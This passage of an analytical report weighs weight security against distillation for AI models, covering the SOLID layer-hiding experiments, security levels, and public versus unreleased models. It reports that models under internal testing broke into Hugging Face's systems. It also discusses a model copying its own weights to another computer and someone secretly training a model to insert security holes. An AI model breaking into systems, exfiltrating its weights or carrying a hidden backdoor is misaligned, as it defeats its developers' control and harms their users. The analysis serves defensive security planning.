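Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested whether hiding a few layers is enough to protect a model. Their method, SOLID, hides the layers closest to the input and leaves the others open so that customers can adapt them. The simulated attacker, who knew the model's architecture and all the visible weights, replaced the hidden layers with random weights and trained the resulting model on the original's answers to about 51,000 questions and instructions.

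For Llama2-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, Huang and colleagues compared the copy's average score on a range of tests with the original's:

| Hidden layers | Copy's score, as a share of the original's |
|---|---|
| Only the last | 77.9% |
| A few closest to the input | 21.9% |
| All | 22.8% |

Hiding a few early layers protected the model as well as hiding everything. These layers contained 2.5% of the weights according to the results table, or 1.25% according to the text. The copies scored about 22%, which overstates their ability because most of their points came from multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, where guessing helps. They got almost nothing right in mathematics and programming.

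The position matters because each layer works on the output of the layer before it. If the attacker gets an early layer slightly wrong, every later layer receives input it wasn't trained for, while an error in the last layer affects only the final step. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized, infinitely deep network. In their experiments, the point where protection weakened varied a lot between models. It came around the fourteenth layer in a Llama model with 7 billion weights, but almost immediately in Microsoft's smaller Phi-2.

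More training data barely helped the attacker when SOLID hid the early layers of the smaller Llama model. Increasing the training set from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the copy's score only from 25.3% to 25.8% of the original's. When only the last layer was hidden, the same increase raised it from 86.5% to 96.9%.

But the experiment makes distillation look much harder than it is. When all layers were hidden, the attacker had to train a 70-billion-weight model from random starting weights on very little data. A real distiller would start from a pretrained model, and could do so here too without using the visible layers. SOLID makes it harder to recover the hidden layers of the developer's model, but it doesn't stop a customer from training a different model on the answers the developer's model gives.

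The result might also help protect against theft. If a thief can't do much with 97.5% of the weights, a company could put its strongest protection around the other 2.5%. Before relying on this, it would need to test it against an attacker with far more than 500,000 examples, because a government that had stolen most of a leading model could afford to spend heavily on reconstructing the rest.

### A public model with close open-weight rivals

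The value of securing weights is the difference between what someone could get by stealing them and what they could get anyway. If a free model is two months behind a company's public one, stealing the weights of the public one gives a thief at most a two-month lead. Google accepts this reasoning, saying that higher security brings limited benefit when similar public models have weaker protection.

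Level 4 would be hard to justify for such a model because it slows research and requires expensive hardware. RAND's lower levels still make sense because many of the same measures protect customers' data and the company's other secrets, and make it harder for an intruder to alter the weights. A company whose model writes software for thousands of customers would have a serious problem if someone secretly trained the model to leave security holes, even if nobody wanted to steal it.

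A competing model should count as close only if it is close in the abilities that matter. Kimi K3 came close to Claude Fable 5 on a general index, but did much worse than the best American models in the simulated network attack. A company that looked only at the general score might conclude that its own model's hacking skills weren't worth protecting.

### A public model that is well ahead

Suppose a company's model is ten months ahead of a competitor's, and the competitor could reduce this to six months through distillation. Stealing the weights would reduce it to zero. Securing the weights then protects six months of the lead, and defenses against distillation protect up to four. (The numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

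Distillation therefore reduces the value of securing the weights in this case, but doesn't come close to eliminating it. If distillation improves until students can nearly match their teachers, guarding the weights of a public model will matter much less. The experiments so far don't suggest that students can do this on broad knowledge or difficult agent tasks, though they can get close on narrow skills.

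A company in this position needs both kinds of protection, because Level 4 security doesn't stop a competitor from using 25,000 fake accounts, and even excellent account checks don't help once an employee has sold the weights. The right balance also depends on the attacker. Stealing the weights is more useful than distillation to a small criminal group, which may not have the staff or computing power to distill a leading model but could easily run a stolen one.

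### An unreleased model

Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query. The company may also be using the model for research, so stealing it could help a thief build even better models. The case for high security is strongest here, and the comparison with competitors' weaker protection doesn't apply because nobody else offers a similar model.

Keeping a model internal is therefore a defense against distillation, and it seems to have worked for Anthropic's Mythos models so far. The defense weakens if the company trains its public models on the internal model's answers, because competitors can then distill some of its abilities from the public models. Keeping a model internal also doesn't protect its weights from theft. Hundreds of employees may need the model for their work, but some of RAND's experts thought weights could be safe only if at most a few dozen people had access to them. Software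 that lets employees use a model without letting them copy its weights would ease this conflict.

An internal model can also cause harm without anyone stealing it. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Security for an unreleased model therefore has to contain the model as well as prevent theft. Some measures do both. For example, a limit on outgoing data would slow down both a thief and a model that tried to copy its own weights to another computer.

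These protections can delay work even before a model is released. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company hadn't said when its largest reinforcement learning run would resume.

Not releasing the model has greater drawbacks. The company gives up sales income that could have paid for security and further research. Customers lose the model's benefits, and security teams can't use it to find flaws in their own software. Outside researchers have fewer chances to discover problems, and the public may not know how capable the company's best model is. Anthropic's policy reduces this last problem by requiring the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days if it decides that an internal model could pose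 significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, in areas such as automated research, though the company makes that judgment itself.

Keeping a model internal makes most sense for a limited time, while the company improves its security and others prepare for what the model can do. If competitors are a few months behind, waiting longer than that gives up the benefits of release without preventing others from having the same ability. If they are years behind, the company could wait longer, but its weights would also be a much more attractive target, and level 3 security would protect them poorly.
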